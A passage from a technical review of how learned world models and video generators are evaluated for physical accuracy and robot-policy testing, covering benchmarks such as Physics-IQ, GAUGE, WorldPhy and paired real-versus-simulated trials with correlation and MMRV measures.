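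The two rankings agree only moderately. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.46, and four of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Some of these pairs had similar scores. P-Video and Cosmos 3 Nano, for example, were less than a point apart on the original test, and their scores varied by about two points between runs. But when Rädsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the videos, results from the same version of the test agreed far better than results from different versions, so chance does not explain the overall difference.

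Most of the change comes from the prompts. Cleaning the recordings and switching to the new formula, while keeping the original prompts, leaves all six models in their original order. The new prompts alone produce three of the four reversals. The fourth, in which HunyuanVideo overtakes Wan 2.2, appears only when the recordings are cleaned as well. Sora 2 gained the most from the new prompts because its camera moved less. Wan 2.2 was the only model to do worse with them, and with its original prompts it would have tied for first place on the cleaned recordings at 34.8. The score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a gap of a few points may reflect the wording more than the physics.

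### The newest scores

Scores have risen since the audit, but the best are still only about half the ceiling. In October 2026, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) listed published scores on the audited test of 42.7 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super and 39.8 for MiniMax H3, both starting from one image. Magi-1, which saw the full three seconds of video, scored 48.4. The paper's method adds an internal forecast of the scene to the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano and picks one of ten candidate videos partway through generation. It scored 45.81 from an image and 52.06 from video. A month later, *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported 38.41 and 47.40 for MiniMax H3 with a planner that specifies the next physical event and checks whether it occurred. LTX-2.5 scored 44.67 from video without a planner.

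A learned environment usually predicts better from three seconds of video than from one frame, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Tests should therefore give it as much history as it will have in use.

Small differences between papers mean little, because the same model can score differently in each. Liu and colleagues measured 42.88 for the unaided MiniMax H3 from video, compared with 37.71 in the October paper. A model behind a commercial service can also change without notice. Rädsch and colleagues' October 2025 run of Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test, but when they repeated the test with the same prompts in April 2026, the average was 12.7.

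Training on the test scenarios also inflates the score. In one experiment, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports that a small Cosmos model scored 51.2 from an image and 55.1 from video. The test used recordings from the left and right cameras, but the model had trained on the centre camera's recordings of the same events. Ordinary training on those recordings, without the new method, reached 41.3 from an image, while the untrained model scored about 31 on all three views. These scores are useful for comparing training methods, but they do not measure how well the model would predict a new event.

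### Measured trajectories instead of video

An overlap score can show that a prediction is wrong, but it doesn't measure the error in quantities such as a ball's speed or a spring's stiffness. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured such quantities in 22 families of experiments, eight with rigid objects, one with a rope, six with textiles, and seven with soft objects such as foam blocks. The tasks include a cube sliding down a slope, a bouncing ball, a pendulum, a tablecloth pulled from under objects, and a twisted block of foam. Sixteen infrared cameras tracked markers on the objects with sub-millimetre accuracy in about 1,560 trials, 20 for each evaluated task. The team also measured the friction, bounciness and stiffness of the materials.

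The team first tested three conventional physics engines: Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. They gave each engine the objects' measured properties and left its other settings at their defaults. For each task, they averaged the real trials into a mean trajectory and calculated how far a typical real trial strayed from it. They then divided the engine's distance from the mean trajectory by that typical distance. A result of 1 means the engine is about as far from the mean as a typical real trial. For textiles and foam, they compared the changing shape of the surface instead of the object's position.

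On the easier tasks, the engines' predictions were as close to the mean as a typical real trial. Genesis had a ratio of 0.58 for a metal cube on a slope, and Isaac Sim had 0.17 for one on a turntable. Impacts and soft materials were much harder. For the bouncing ball, the best engine was 15.6 times as far from the mean as a typical real trial, or 5.6 times when the comparison allowed for differences in timing. The best ratios for foam were between 10 and 15. No engine was best on every task. When the team flung a piece of satin, Genesis had a ratio of 8.5 and Isaac Sim had 128.

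The ratio depends on how repeatable the experiment is as well as how good the engine is, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee a small error. Isaac Sim's position errors were similar, at about 23 for the sliding cube and 27, in the same units, for wedges and pyramids falling into grooves. But the real cube varied more than twice as much between trials, so its ratio was 0.61, compared with 1.53 for the wedges and pyramids.

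Studies such as DreamTrue and WorldFailBench use a conventional simulator as the reference for a learned environment. These simulators may have errors of the same kind, especially at impacts. If a learned environment disagrees with the simulator when the cup hits the shelf, the simulator may be wrong.

### Video models with the right curve and the wrong numbers

The GAUGE team then gave six video models the first image from each of five rigid-object experiments, along with a text description. Software tracked the object in each generated video and used its known size to convert pixels into metres. The team checked the mathematical form of the motion separately from its numerical values. For example, if an object starts from rest and accelerates steadily, its distance plotted against the square of time should be a straight line, and the acceleration can be calculated from its slope.

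Most values measured from the generated videos were far from the real ones. A falling ball should accelerate at 9.81 metres per second squared. The closest model, Seedance 2.0, produced 1.84, and the video that best fitted steady acceleration showed only 0.088. For the wooden cube on the slope, the best model came fairly close, with 2.06 against a measured 2.58. For the metal cube, the best result was 0.43 against 2.67. Two models produced pendulums that fitted a smooth oscillation almost perfectly, but their swings took 1.90 and 1.93 seconds instead of 1.06. Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which one strikes and another flies off. Six of the ten combinations of model and prompt produced no usable video of it, and the best passed on 76 percent of the momentum.

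Slow motion could explain part of this. A video that runs at half speed shows a quarter of the true acceleration and doubles the period of a pendulum. But no single change in playback speed would correct Wan 2.7's videos, because its pendulum would have to run about 1.7 times faster and its falling ball nearly eight times faster to match real motion.

For a robot, such errors can matter more than a visibly odd image. A policy trained to catch a cup that falls at a fifth of the real acceleration would learn to move far too late. However, the test covers only a small part of what a robot encounters. It tracks motion in two dimensions, and Wang, Feng and colleagues left textiles and soft objects out of the video comparison because the models still handle them poorly and two-dimensional tracks cannot describe them. The results also depend on the prompt. When it included a list of things to avoid,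 the motion of Cosmos 3 Super's bouncing ball fit steady acceleration much better, but that of its sliding wooden cube fit much worse.

### One recording is not the only valid outcome

The main objection to all such comparisons is that the same event can turn out in more than one way. A domino may fall slightly to the left in one take and to the right in another, and a model that predicts the second outcome loses points if the camera recorded the first. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the audited test still has this problem. Tests that check physical laws without a recording avoid it.

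The second take only partly solves this problem. Two real takes share only about two-thirds of the area in which anything moves, so it would be unfair to score models against perfect overlap. Dividing by the overlap between takes corrects for this on average, but one repeat is a poor estimate of how much an event varies. The old formula smoothed out some of the resulting noise by averaging the ceiling over all scenarios. The new one uses a separate ceiling for each sample, so models are scored more strictly on scenarios whose two takes happened to match closely.

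Capping each ratio at 1 adds a bias. In a hypothetical case, a ball on a ridge rolls left or right with equal probability, and two videos overlap by 0.8 if the ball goes the same way in both and by 0.1 if it does not. A perfect model also sends the ball each way half the time. If the two real takes agree, the ceiling is 0.8 and the model's ratio is 1 or 0.125, depending on which way its ball rolls. If they disagree, the ceiling is 0.1 and the capped ratio is always 1. The model therefore averages about 0.78, even though it is perfect. Over many such scenarios, the old formula would give it a score of 1.

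Most Physics-IQ scenarios are far more predictable than this, so the objection probably does not explain most of the gap between current models and the ceiling. Liu and colleagues manually compared 100 videos from each of two generators with the recordings and found that in most failures, the generated video omitted an expected event or replaced it with another. Some replacements could in principle be valid alternatives, but not the one in which a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back up onto the table.

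Another response is to let the model try several times. *GEOPHYS* (2026) generates up to 16 continuations per scenario and picks the one closest to the recording, which gives the best score that any method of choosing among them could reach. This avoids penalizing a model for predicting a different valid outcome. However, a model can also score well by scattering its guesses widely and hitting the right outcome by luck, so this method cannot establish that the model gives each outcome the right probability.

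Those probabilities often matter most for a learned environment. Suppose a cup near the edge of a shelf stays up in 70 percent of real trials and falls in 30 percent. A model that reproduces these odds matches a randomly chosen recording 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model in which the cup never falls matches 70 percent of the time. Scoring single predictions against single recordings therefore favours the second model, even though it leaves out every fall.

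GAUGE's 20 trials per task are a better basis because they show how widely real outcomes vary. But its engine scores use the distance to the mean trajectory, which can mislead when outcomes split. If half the balls roll left and half roll right, the mean runs down the middle, where no ball went. The alternative is to compare how often each outcome occurs, but 20 trials are too few to measure this precisely. If the true fall rate were 30 percent, they would estimate it only to within about 20 percentage points either way.

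## Testing physical laws directly and asking judges

A law of physics holds however a particular ball bounces. Evaluators can therefore test whether a generated video obeys the law without a recording of the real event, and without penalizing the model for predicting a different valid outcome. However, generated videos are hard to measure because nobody knows how many metres a pixel covers or how much time passes between frames.

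### Ratios that need no ruler or clock

Evaluators can avoid both unknowns by choosing a ratio in which they cancel. If a ball leaves the ground at speed v and angle θ, and air resistance is negligible, its greatest height H and its range R are

$$H = \frac{v^2\sin^2\theta}{2g}, \qquad R = \frac{2v^2\sin\theta\cos\theta}{g}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{\tan\theta}{4}.$$

At 45° the tangent is 1, so the ball must rise to exactly a quarter of its range. This ratio doesn't depend on the launch speed or the strength of gravity. It doesn't depend on the size of a pixel either, because H and R are both in pixels. An arc that rises 120 pixels and spans 400 has a ratio of 0.3, which is wrong for a 45° launch at any scale. But the ball may have left at 50° instead, which would give a ratio of almost 0.3.

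Pendulums also provide a test that doesn't require knowing the video's frame rate. For small swings, the period is 2π√(L/g), which depends on the length L but not on the mass. Two pendulums of equal length in the same video should therefore take the same number of frames per swing, even if one bob is much heavier. If one takes 24 frames and the other 30, the ratio of their periods is 0.8 instead of 1.

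When a ball rolls without slipping, one full turn carries it forward by its circumference, so its speed v equals its rate of turning ω times its radius R, and v/(ωR) = 1. A ball with a radius of 40 pixels that turns 0.1 radians per frame should advance 4 pixels per frame, and if it advances 6, it is skidding.

However, a ratio cannot reveal an error in a quantity it cancels, such as the strength of gravity. A ball thrown on the Moon passes the 45° test. A ball dropped under any constant gravity covers distances in the proportion 1:3:5 in successive equal intervals. A video in which it falls at a fifth of the real acceleration, like the best one in GAUGE, could therefore pass a test of those proportions. Ratios also don't correct for perspective, so the camera has to face the motion squarely.

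### Forty experiments and one score

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind, with 40 tasks covering mechanics, optics, fluids, melting and freezing, electromagnetism, sand and surface tension. An image generator drew the first frame of each scene, and the team revised the images and text prompts until trial videos showed the quantity to be measured. Eight video models produced four videos per task, 1,280 in all. Software outlined the objects, tracked points on them and fitted lines and curves to measure angles, periods or liquid levels.

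The formula 1/(1 + |e|/a) converts an error e into a score, where a is a tolerance fixed for each measurement. An error equal to the tolerance scores one half. The tolerance for the 45° throw is 0.10, so the arc with a ratio of 0.3, an error of 0.05, scores 0.67. The physical score P is the average of the scores for a task's one or two measurements, expressed on a scale from 0 to 100.

A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, separately gives each video a consistency score C, also from 0 to 100, for whether the objects persist and the event is clear enough to measure. The physical score counts only if C reaches 80:

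$$S = \begin{cases} 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P & \text{if } C \ge 80,\\ 0.15\,C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best model, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76. MiniMax H3 followed with 54.89 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46, and CogVideoX1.5-5B came last with 18.81. Models did badly on some very simple events. The free-fall videos all passed the consistency check but averaged only 26.61, and about 15 of those points came from consistency. When one ball strikes another of equal mass, their combined momentum should stay the same, but no model scored above 26.06 on this task.

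The cut-off at 80 has a large effect. A video with perfect physics scores 97 if its consistency is 80 but 11.85 if it is 79. The cut-off can also change how models rank. VBVR-Wan2.2 had a higher average physical score than Cosmos 3 Super, 37.52 against 35.44, but its overall score was almost five points lower because its videos were much less consistent. A video with no correct physics can still earn 15 points.

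Sometimes the cut-off corrects a weak measurement. In one task, water freezes in a straight-sided vessel and should become about 9 percent taller. The tolerance is so wide that a video in which the water never expands would still get a physical score of about 96. The four videos from Wan2.2-I2V-A14B averaged 95.76, but their overall score was 0 because they failed the consistency check, which may well have been right. The tolerance is also wide for liquid settling in a U-shaped tube, where levels that differ by a tenth of the frame's height still score 0.91. All eight models scored above 93 on that task, but the wide tolerance makes those scores less impressive than they look.

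A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the software usually records zero when it runs but cannot measure a quantity. In the hardest task, a floating block of ice melts and drops the stone frozen inside it. The water level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume once it sinks. All eight models had a physical score of zero. The level may have moved the wrong way or changed too little to measure, or the ice may never have melted.

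Gao and colleagues checked the measurements on 480 simple animations that they programmed to obey the laws. The average physical score was 97.53, so the software gives correct physics high scores in clean images. The check does not show that wrong physics scores low, because none of the animations broke a law, and the freezing task suggests that wrong physics sometimes does not score low.

They also compared the physical scores with human ratings. In 917 pairs of videos of the same task, the scores matched a human rater's ranking, including ties, 51.6 percent of the time. When Qwen3.6-27B rated the physics directly from 24 frames, it matched the rater 43.4 percent of the time. Human raters matched each other on only 56.6 percent of these pairs, so the scores came fairly close to human agreement. The team bypassed the consistency score for the animations and left it out of the human comparison,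 so neither check covers it.

### Measuring gravity in metres

Testing physical constants directly requires a known scale. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a checkerboard of known size behind each real scene and kept the objects moving in a plane parallel to the camera, so that they could convert pixels into metres. They then fitted a curve to a falling object's positions to calculate its acceleration. On their own recordings, this gave 9.78 metres per second squared for free fall, close to the true value of 9.81.

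NVIDIA's Cosmos models then continued the opening frames of such recordings. The version of Cosmos 2 with 2 billion parameters averaged 8.93 for free fall, close to the real value, but with a variation of ±4.79 between videos. Cosmos 2.5 averaged 4.78, with nearly as much variation. A policy trained in such an environment would be exposed to a different gravity in almost every rollout.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that models do about as well on simulated scenes as on real ones. For gravity, though, the ranking of Cosmos 2 and Cosmos 2.5 reversed between the two. In simulated scenes, the average acceleration was 4.29 for Cosmos 2 and 10.49 for Cosmos 2.5. Given the variation, neither average is a dependable property of the model. Models that start from a single still image mostly did worse. CogVideoX averaged −0.23 in the simulated scenes, so its objects accelerated slightly upwards.

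The benchmark also estimates friction from a block sliding down a ramp. If the ramp has angle θ and the block accelerates at a, the friction coefficient is (g sin θ − a)/(g cos θ). It estimates viscosity from the steady speed of a steel ball sinking through glycerine, corn syrup or honey. Most models correctly gave rubber more friction than plastic, but their ordering of the three liquids by viscosity was close to chance.

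### Smooth motion that ignores friction

A model may also leave a physical condition out of its predictions. In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that trains a policy inside its own learned environment. DreamerV3 had learned that environment from a simulated two-legged walker, so a conventional physics simulator stood in for reality.

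Their measure, the imagined Kinematic-Consistency Error (iKCE), compares each predicted state x̂ with a simple extrapolation from the one before:

$$\mathrm{iKCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\hat x_{t+1} - \mathrm{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\|^2.$$

The rule kin ignores all forces. In the main experiment, it assumes that the walker's body keeps its current vertical speed for the next 25 milliseconds. Real walking breaks this rule whenever a foot strikes the ground, while a model that only extrapolated would score zero, so a low value is not a sign of good physics.

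The team varied the friction of the ground from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The policy, trained only at normal friction, failed when the ground became slippery. Its reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. In the physics simulator, iKCE rose as friction fell, by about two-thirds for a tenfold drop on the fitted line, but in the learned environment it stayed flat. So iKCE can detect the change in friction, but the learned environment's rollouts did not reflect it. Noise in the joint readings changed iKCE in both environments, so the learned one was sensitive to some changes.

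There are two innocent explanations. The model had never seen any other friction during training. Each rollout also started from only five observations, or 125 milliseconds, which is less than one stride and may contain no information about how slippery the ground is. Schäfer and colleagues addressed the first explanation by training another version on the full range of friction. Its rollouts were also flat, though the difference between its slope and the simulator's was not statistically clear. They leave the second open, and even a perfect model might not be able to respond to friction after so short a start.

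The result still matters for testing because the rollouts had the same smooth vertical motion on slippery ground as on normal ground. An evaluator who checked only whether the motion looked plausible would have found nothing wrong as the policy began to fail. To detect the problem, the evaluator has to change the friction and check that the predictions change with it. The rollouts also have to be long enough for friction to matter. Even in the physics simulator, it made a clear difference over 64 steps but not over 16.

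### How well automated judges see physics

Evaluators can't use a ratio to tell whether a gripper is really holding a cup. For questions like this, they ask people or, because it is cheaper, a vision-language model. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. If the prompt describes a ball falling on a pillow, the judge first answers whether there is a ball and a pillow, then whether the ball falls, and then whether the pillow gives way under it. A "no" to one question also counts as a "no" to every question that depends on it.

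The later questions are much harder for the judge. According to figures Gao and colleagues quote from this work, GPT-5.5 answered 88.4 percent of the object questions correctly but only 64.6 percent of the physics questions, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The questions themselves were good, since scores based on people's answers agreed well with human ratings of the videos. When GPT-5.5 answered them, the scores had a correlation of 0.478 with the overall human rating, compared with 0.382 when a model was asked about the video directly.

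The same weakness appears in robot videos. For *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four people with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated videos on seven criteria. Six are physical: whether objects keep their identity, whether they keep their shape, whether joints move properly, whether solids pass through each other, whether contact explains each movement, and whether support and motion make sense. The seventh is whether the video follows the instruction. The team trained its own judge on most of the more than 12,000 ratings, then tested it and several general models on 1,400 held-out ratings, of which 610 recorded a violation and 790 did not.

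Accuracy alone does not show what kinds of errors the judges make. A judge that always answered "no violation" would be right 56 percent of the time but miss every violation. Each judge's published accuracy and F1 score, combined with the numbers of cases with and without violations, determine how many violations it caught.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Violations caught (%) | False alarms (% of sound items) |
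|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPhy's trained judge | 73.7 | 57 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1 | 50 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8 | 5 | 1 |

The general models are too lenient. GPT-6 Astra missed two-thirds of the violations, and Qwen3.6-27B, which also provides the consistency score in the Last Exam, missed nearly all of them. Qwen's miss rate doesn't carry over directly to the Last Exam, because Gao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each task and their check rejected 43 percent of the videos for the hardest tasks. But it is a reason to have people test the check.

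In one video from MiniMax H3, a spoon rises from a counter and moves with the gripper although one jaw never touches it. The human raters and the trained judge marked both the contact and the support as wrong, but GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash marked both as correct. Gemini's explanation was that the gripper pushed the spoon along the counter, which would have been reasonable if the spoon had stayed on the counter.

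### Robot videos under a trained judge

Chu and colleagues then used their judge to score 13 video models on 300 robot tasks, each with a starting image and an instruction. Kling 3.0, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0 scored highest, between 6.55 and 6.60 out of 7, while CogVideoX1.5-5B scored 1.10. Every model's two lowest scores were for contact and for support and motion. Even the top three passed these only 83 to 86 percent of the time. The six best models also did worst with a camera on the robot's wrist. MiniMax H3, for example, scored 5.99 from the wrist camera and 6.94 from the head camera.

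These scores come from the trained judge, not from people, and its errors are too large for a difference of 0.05 points to separate the three leaders. The judge is least accurate on support and motion, at 65.8 percent, and on contact, at 69.5 percent. False alarms may partly explain the low scores there, while missed violations raise them. The large gaps are more reliable. In two further tests with 50 pairs of videos each, the judge agreed with human preferences on 39 pairs from models in its training data and on 38 pairs from other models, so it has not simply learned the quirks of a few generators.

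### Turning a video back into robot commands

*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of generated robot videos, one with people and one with a robot. In the first, 13 people tried to tell real videos from generated ones. Models that fooled them more often tended to score higher for visual quality (correlation 0.87) and physics (correlation 0.75). The physics score combines several measures, such as how closely the arm's path matches the real one and a rating from a trained judge.

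The second test uses an inverse dynamics model, which does the reverse of a learned environment by inferring the action that led from one state to the next. For instance, if the gripper is three centimetres lower in the next frame, the inferred command is to move down three centimetres. The team applied a model trained on real robot recordings to the generated videos of nine tasks, then ran the inferred commands on a real robot.

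| Video model | Benchmark score (0–100) | Success on the robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hailuo | 52.55 | 2.47 |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 50.74 | 18.52 |
| WoW-wan | 47.66 | 40.74 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 44.40 | 8.64 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 41.93 | 0 |
| Wan2.1 | 41.18 | 0 |
| CogVideoX | 40.12 | 0 |
| Kling | 37.93 | 9.88 |

Fan and colleagues describe most models as collapsing to about 0 percent. Three never succeeded, and three succeeded in less than 10 percent of attempts. The two that did better are the team's own. Both had trained on robot data, and the nine tasks came from the team's recordings, so part of their lead may come from being tested on tasks that favor them.

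The table gives little support for the team's claim that models with higher benchmark scores also succeed more often on the robot. The correlation across the eight models is only about 0.37, which could easily arise by chance. Hailuo has the highest benchmark score but the lowest success rate of the models that succeeded at all. The benchmark score has a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings of the videos, so those ratings also appear to be a poor guide to whether a robot can act on a video.

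The robot test is mainly evidence about the arm's motion. The robot may fail even when the video's physics was right, because the inverse dynamics model can infer the wrong actions from images unlike those it learned from, for instance if the gripper has a slightly different shape. And because the real cup obeys real physics, the robot can succeed with the right arm movements even if the cup in the video floated up to meet the gripper.

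### Measurement and judgement compared

A measurement gives a result that anyone can check, but each one needs its own scene, assumptions and software. The Last Exam needed 40 separate procedures for 40 tasks, nearly all with a fixed camera and a plain background. Tracking can fail when a ball changes shape or passes behind another object, and then its motion can't be tested against physical laws. A judge can assess a cluttered kitchen without preparation and recognise failures that nobody defined in advance.

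But judges tend to fail in the same places as the models they assess. In WorldPhy, the trained judge was least accurate on the two physical criteria on which the video models scored lowest. Both criteria depend on small, brief details at the point of contact. WorldPhy's judges received five frames per second, so a gap between gripper and cup that lasted a tenth of a second could fall between two frames. A developer who trains a video model to score well with such a judge could end up with errors that the judge cannot detect.

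Direct tests of physical laws and judges' ratings agree on the order of models that clearly differ in quality. Four models appear in both the Last Exam and WorldPhy, and both rank MiniMax H3 first, followed by Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and CogVideoX1.5-5B. But the scores differ widely. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, for example, gets 89 percent of the available points in WorldPhy and 36 percent in the Last Exam. The two benchmarks use different tasks and standards. WorldPhy's judge looks for visible violations of physical laws, while the Last Exam measures how far a quantity is from its correct value.

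Like Physics-IQ, neither benchmark gives the models any robot commands, so neither tests how they respond to actions.

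## Paired trials in the learned environment and in reality

A paired trial tests whether a policy that succeeds in the learned environment also succeeds on the robot. The evaluator runs a policy on the physical robot and notes whether it succeeds, then runs the same policy in the learned environment, starting from the same first camera images, and notes the outcome. The evaluator repeats this for several policies from many starting positions to get a real and a simulated success rate for each policy.

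The starting positions have to match because placement affects difficulty. If the cup stands near the edge of the table in the real trials and in the middle in the generated ones, a gap between the two success rates may come from the placement rather than the model.

### The measures and a worked example

The simplest measure is the success-rate error, the average absolute difference in percentage points between success rates in the learned environment and in reality. Most studies also report the Pearson correlation between the two rates across policies. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) called this the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, a study of navigation robots in a conventional simulator. Li and colleagues added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) in 2024 for their SIMPLER scenes. *WorldEval* (2025) applied the correlation and MMRV to a video model,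 comparing it with over 1,000 real trials.

MMRV looks at every pair of policies. Let s be a policy's real success rate, ŝ its simulated rate and K the number of policies. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, give the formula used in SIMPLER's code:

$$v_{ij} = |s_i - s_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat s_i > \hat s_j) \ne (s_i > s_j)\big], \qquad \mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\ne i} v_{ij}.$$

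The bracket equals 1 if the simulation puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes the largest real gap across which the simulation misordered it. Take three policies for the cup task:

| Policy | Real rate | Simulated rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The simulation wrongly ranks B above A, and their real rates differ by 0.20. It places C correctly, so the MMRV is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3, or 0.133. The Pearson correlation is calculated from each rate's deviation from its column mean. Multiplying the real and simulated deviations for each policy and adding the products gives 0.135. The squared deviations add up to 0.127 for the real rates and 0.185 for the simulated ones, so the correlation is 0.135/√(0.127 × 0.185), or 0.88. The success-rate error is 11.7 percentage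 points.

Subtracting 0.20 from every simulated rate leaves 0.50, 0.55 and 0. The rates keep their order and their distances from the mean, so the MMRV is still 0.133 and the correlation is still 0.88. But the success-rate error rises to 21.7 points, and a developer would believe that policy A fails half the time. A developer therefore cannot tell from correlation and MMRV alone whether a policy is good enough to use.

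Both measures also depend on which policies the evaluator picks. MMRV cannot exceed the largest real gap, so six policies whose real rates lie within 5 points of each other score at most 0.05 even if the simulation reverses their order. Pearson correlation, by contrast, rises easily when the set includes one very poor policy and one excellent one, because almost any simulation will separate the two.

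### Three recent designs

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) starts a video model from a single real frame, lets the policy act in it, and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task succeeded. The paper reports that simulated success rates correlate highly with real ones and that the video model preserves rankings across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. The real rates came from another group's published trials. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the test with five video models, using WorldGym's three policies and 17 tasks from Bridge, a collection of robot recordings.

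*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an earlier version of the WorldGym work, found that the video model underrated policies whose actions resembled its training data and overrated policies whose actions did not. This bias did not change the rankings in those tests, which used a conventional simulator as the reference, but it would if a familiar policy were only slightly better than an unfamiliar one. For example, if the familiar policy succeeds 70 percent of the time and the unfamiliar one 62 percent, underrating the first by 5 points and overrating the second by 5 would reverse their order.

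*PlayWorld* used far more policies, 18 in total. It trained some from scratch and fine-tuned others from an existing robot model, varying the number and quality of demonstrations so that the policies would fail in different ways. Each policy ran 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the learned environment, in closed loop. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.877. For several policies, *PlayWorld* also compared the kinds of failure in the two settings and found broadly similar proportions.

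Tu and colleagues tested a learned environment called HF-WM on six policies from RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies. They used 90 matched sessions per policy and had GPT-5 judge the generated videos. Success rates in the model and in reality had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 points. The MMRV was 0.002, entirely because one pair of policies tied in the model but differed by a single success in reality.

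These are the best figures of the three, but they come from an easier test. HF-WM received the first image of each session and the actions that the policy had already taken, so errors in the generated images could not affect the policy's later actions, whereas in closed loop they can. The recorded actions can also reveal the outcome. If the gripper missed the cup in reality, the policy probably reached again, and a judge who sees the second reach can guess that the first attempt failed. The method also saves no robot time when the actions come from a robot that has already attempted the task. The results are good evidence that HF-WM predicts the consequences of given actions, but weaker evidence that it could replace the robot in testing a new policy.

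### How little a few policies establish

With three policies, chance alone often produces an impressive result. Simulated rates unrelated to reality would still put three policies in the right order one time in six. If the rates followed a bell curve, they would match or exceed the worked example's correlation of 0.88 about 16 percent of the time. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, a correlation must exceed 0.997 with three policies, 0.81 with six and 0.71 with eight.

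*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two learned environments by correlation and MMRV across three policies, with five real and 11 simulated runs per policy on each of three tasks. The newer environment scores better on both measures, but with so few policies and runs, this is weak evidence that it would also rank a fourth policy better. The evidence is clearer that both environments made the tasks too easy.

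HF-WM's 0.983 passes the test comfortably, but its standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.998. More sessions would make the six points more precise but would not show how a seventh policy would perform.

Random variation in the trials, by contrast, lowers the correlation. Over 20 runs, a policy that succeeds half the time will typically score about 11 percentage points too high or too low. If the true success rates of PlayWorld's 18 policies were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.94. PlayWorld's 0.877, from a closed-loop test with three times as many policies, is arguably better evidence of transfer than HF-WM's 0.983.

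Some studies get more data points by counting each policy-task pair separately. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 over 12 such pairs in closed loop, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for the older model Ctrl-World. But a correlation over pairs depends both on how well the model predicts which tasks are hard and on how well it predicts which policies are good. Suppose two policies succeed at rates of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one, while the model predicts 0.8 and 0.9 on the easy task and 0.1 and 0.2 on the hard one. The model ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks, yet the correlation over the four pairs is 0.96. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports correlations over all 51 pairs and over the 17 tasks for each policy. The per-policy correlations measure only how well the model predicts which tasks are hard for that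 policy.

A learned environment's results can correlate strongly with a simulator's and still misrank the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight versions of one policy from the same 300 starting states in a conventional simulator and in two learned environments. One of these, a fine-tuned version of the video generator Wan 2.2, had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator. The three best versions had success rates of 79, 82 and 85 percent in the simulator but 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 percent in Wan 2.2, so the best version came last of the three. The correlation came largely from the weaker versions, but developers mostly use such tests to choose among their best candidates. The other learned environment, PrimeSim's own model, ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator, and its success rates were never more than 7 points off.

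| Study | What the correlation covers | Reference | Policy reacts to the model | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | 18 policies, 20 real and 50 simulated runs each | Robot | Yes | 0.877 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 policies, 90 matched sessions each | Robot | No | 0.983 |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 policy–task pairs | Robot | Yes | 0.95 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies, 300 matched starts each | Simulator | Yes | 0.99 |
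| *DreamTrue* | 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, 10 runs each | Simulator | No | 0.964 |

The numbers in the last column can't be compared across rows, because each row has different policies, tasks and rules. The results also may not carry over to other policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a learned environment tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

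A learned environment's accuracy on one task may not carry over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared six learned environments with a real robot on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, using four policy versions for each task. The most accurate environment varied with the task and with what they measured. Ctrl-World's error on the stage at which policies failed was twice as large for sweeping as for clothes, but its error on the type of failure was slightly smaller for sweeping.

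### Invented successes

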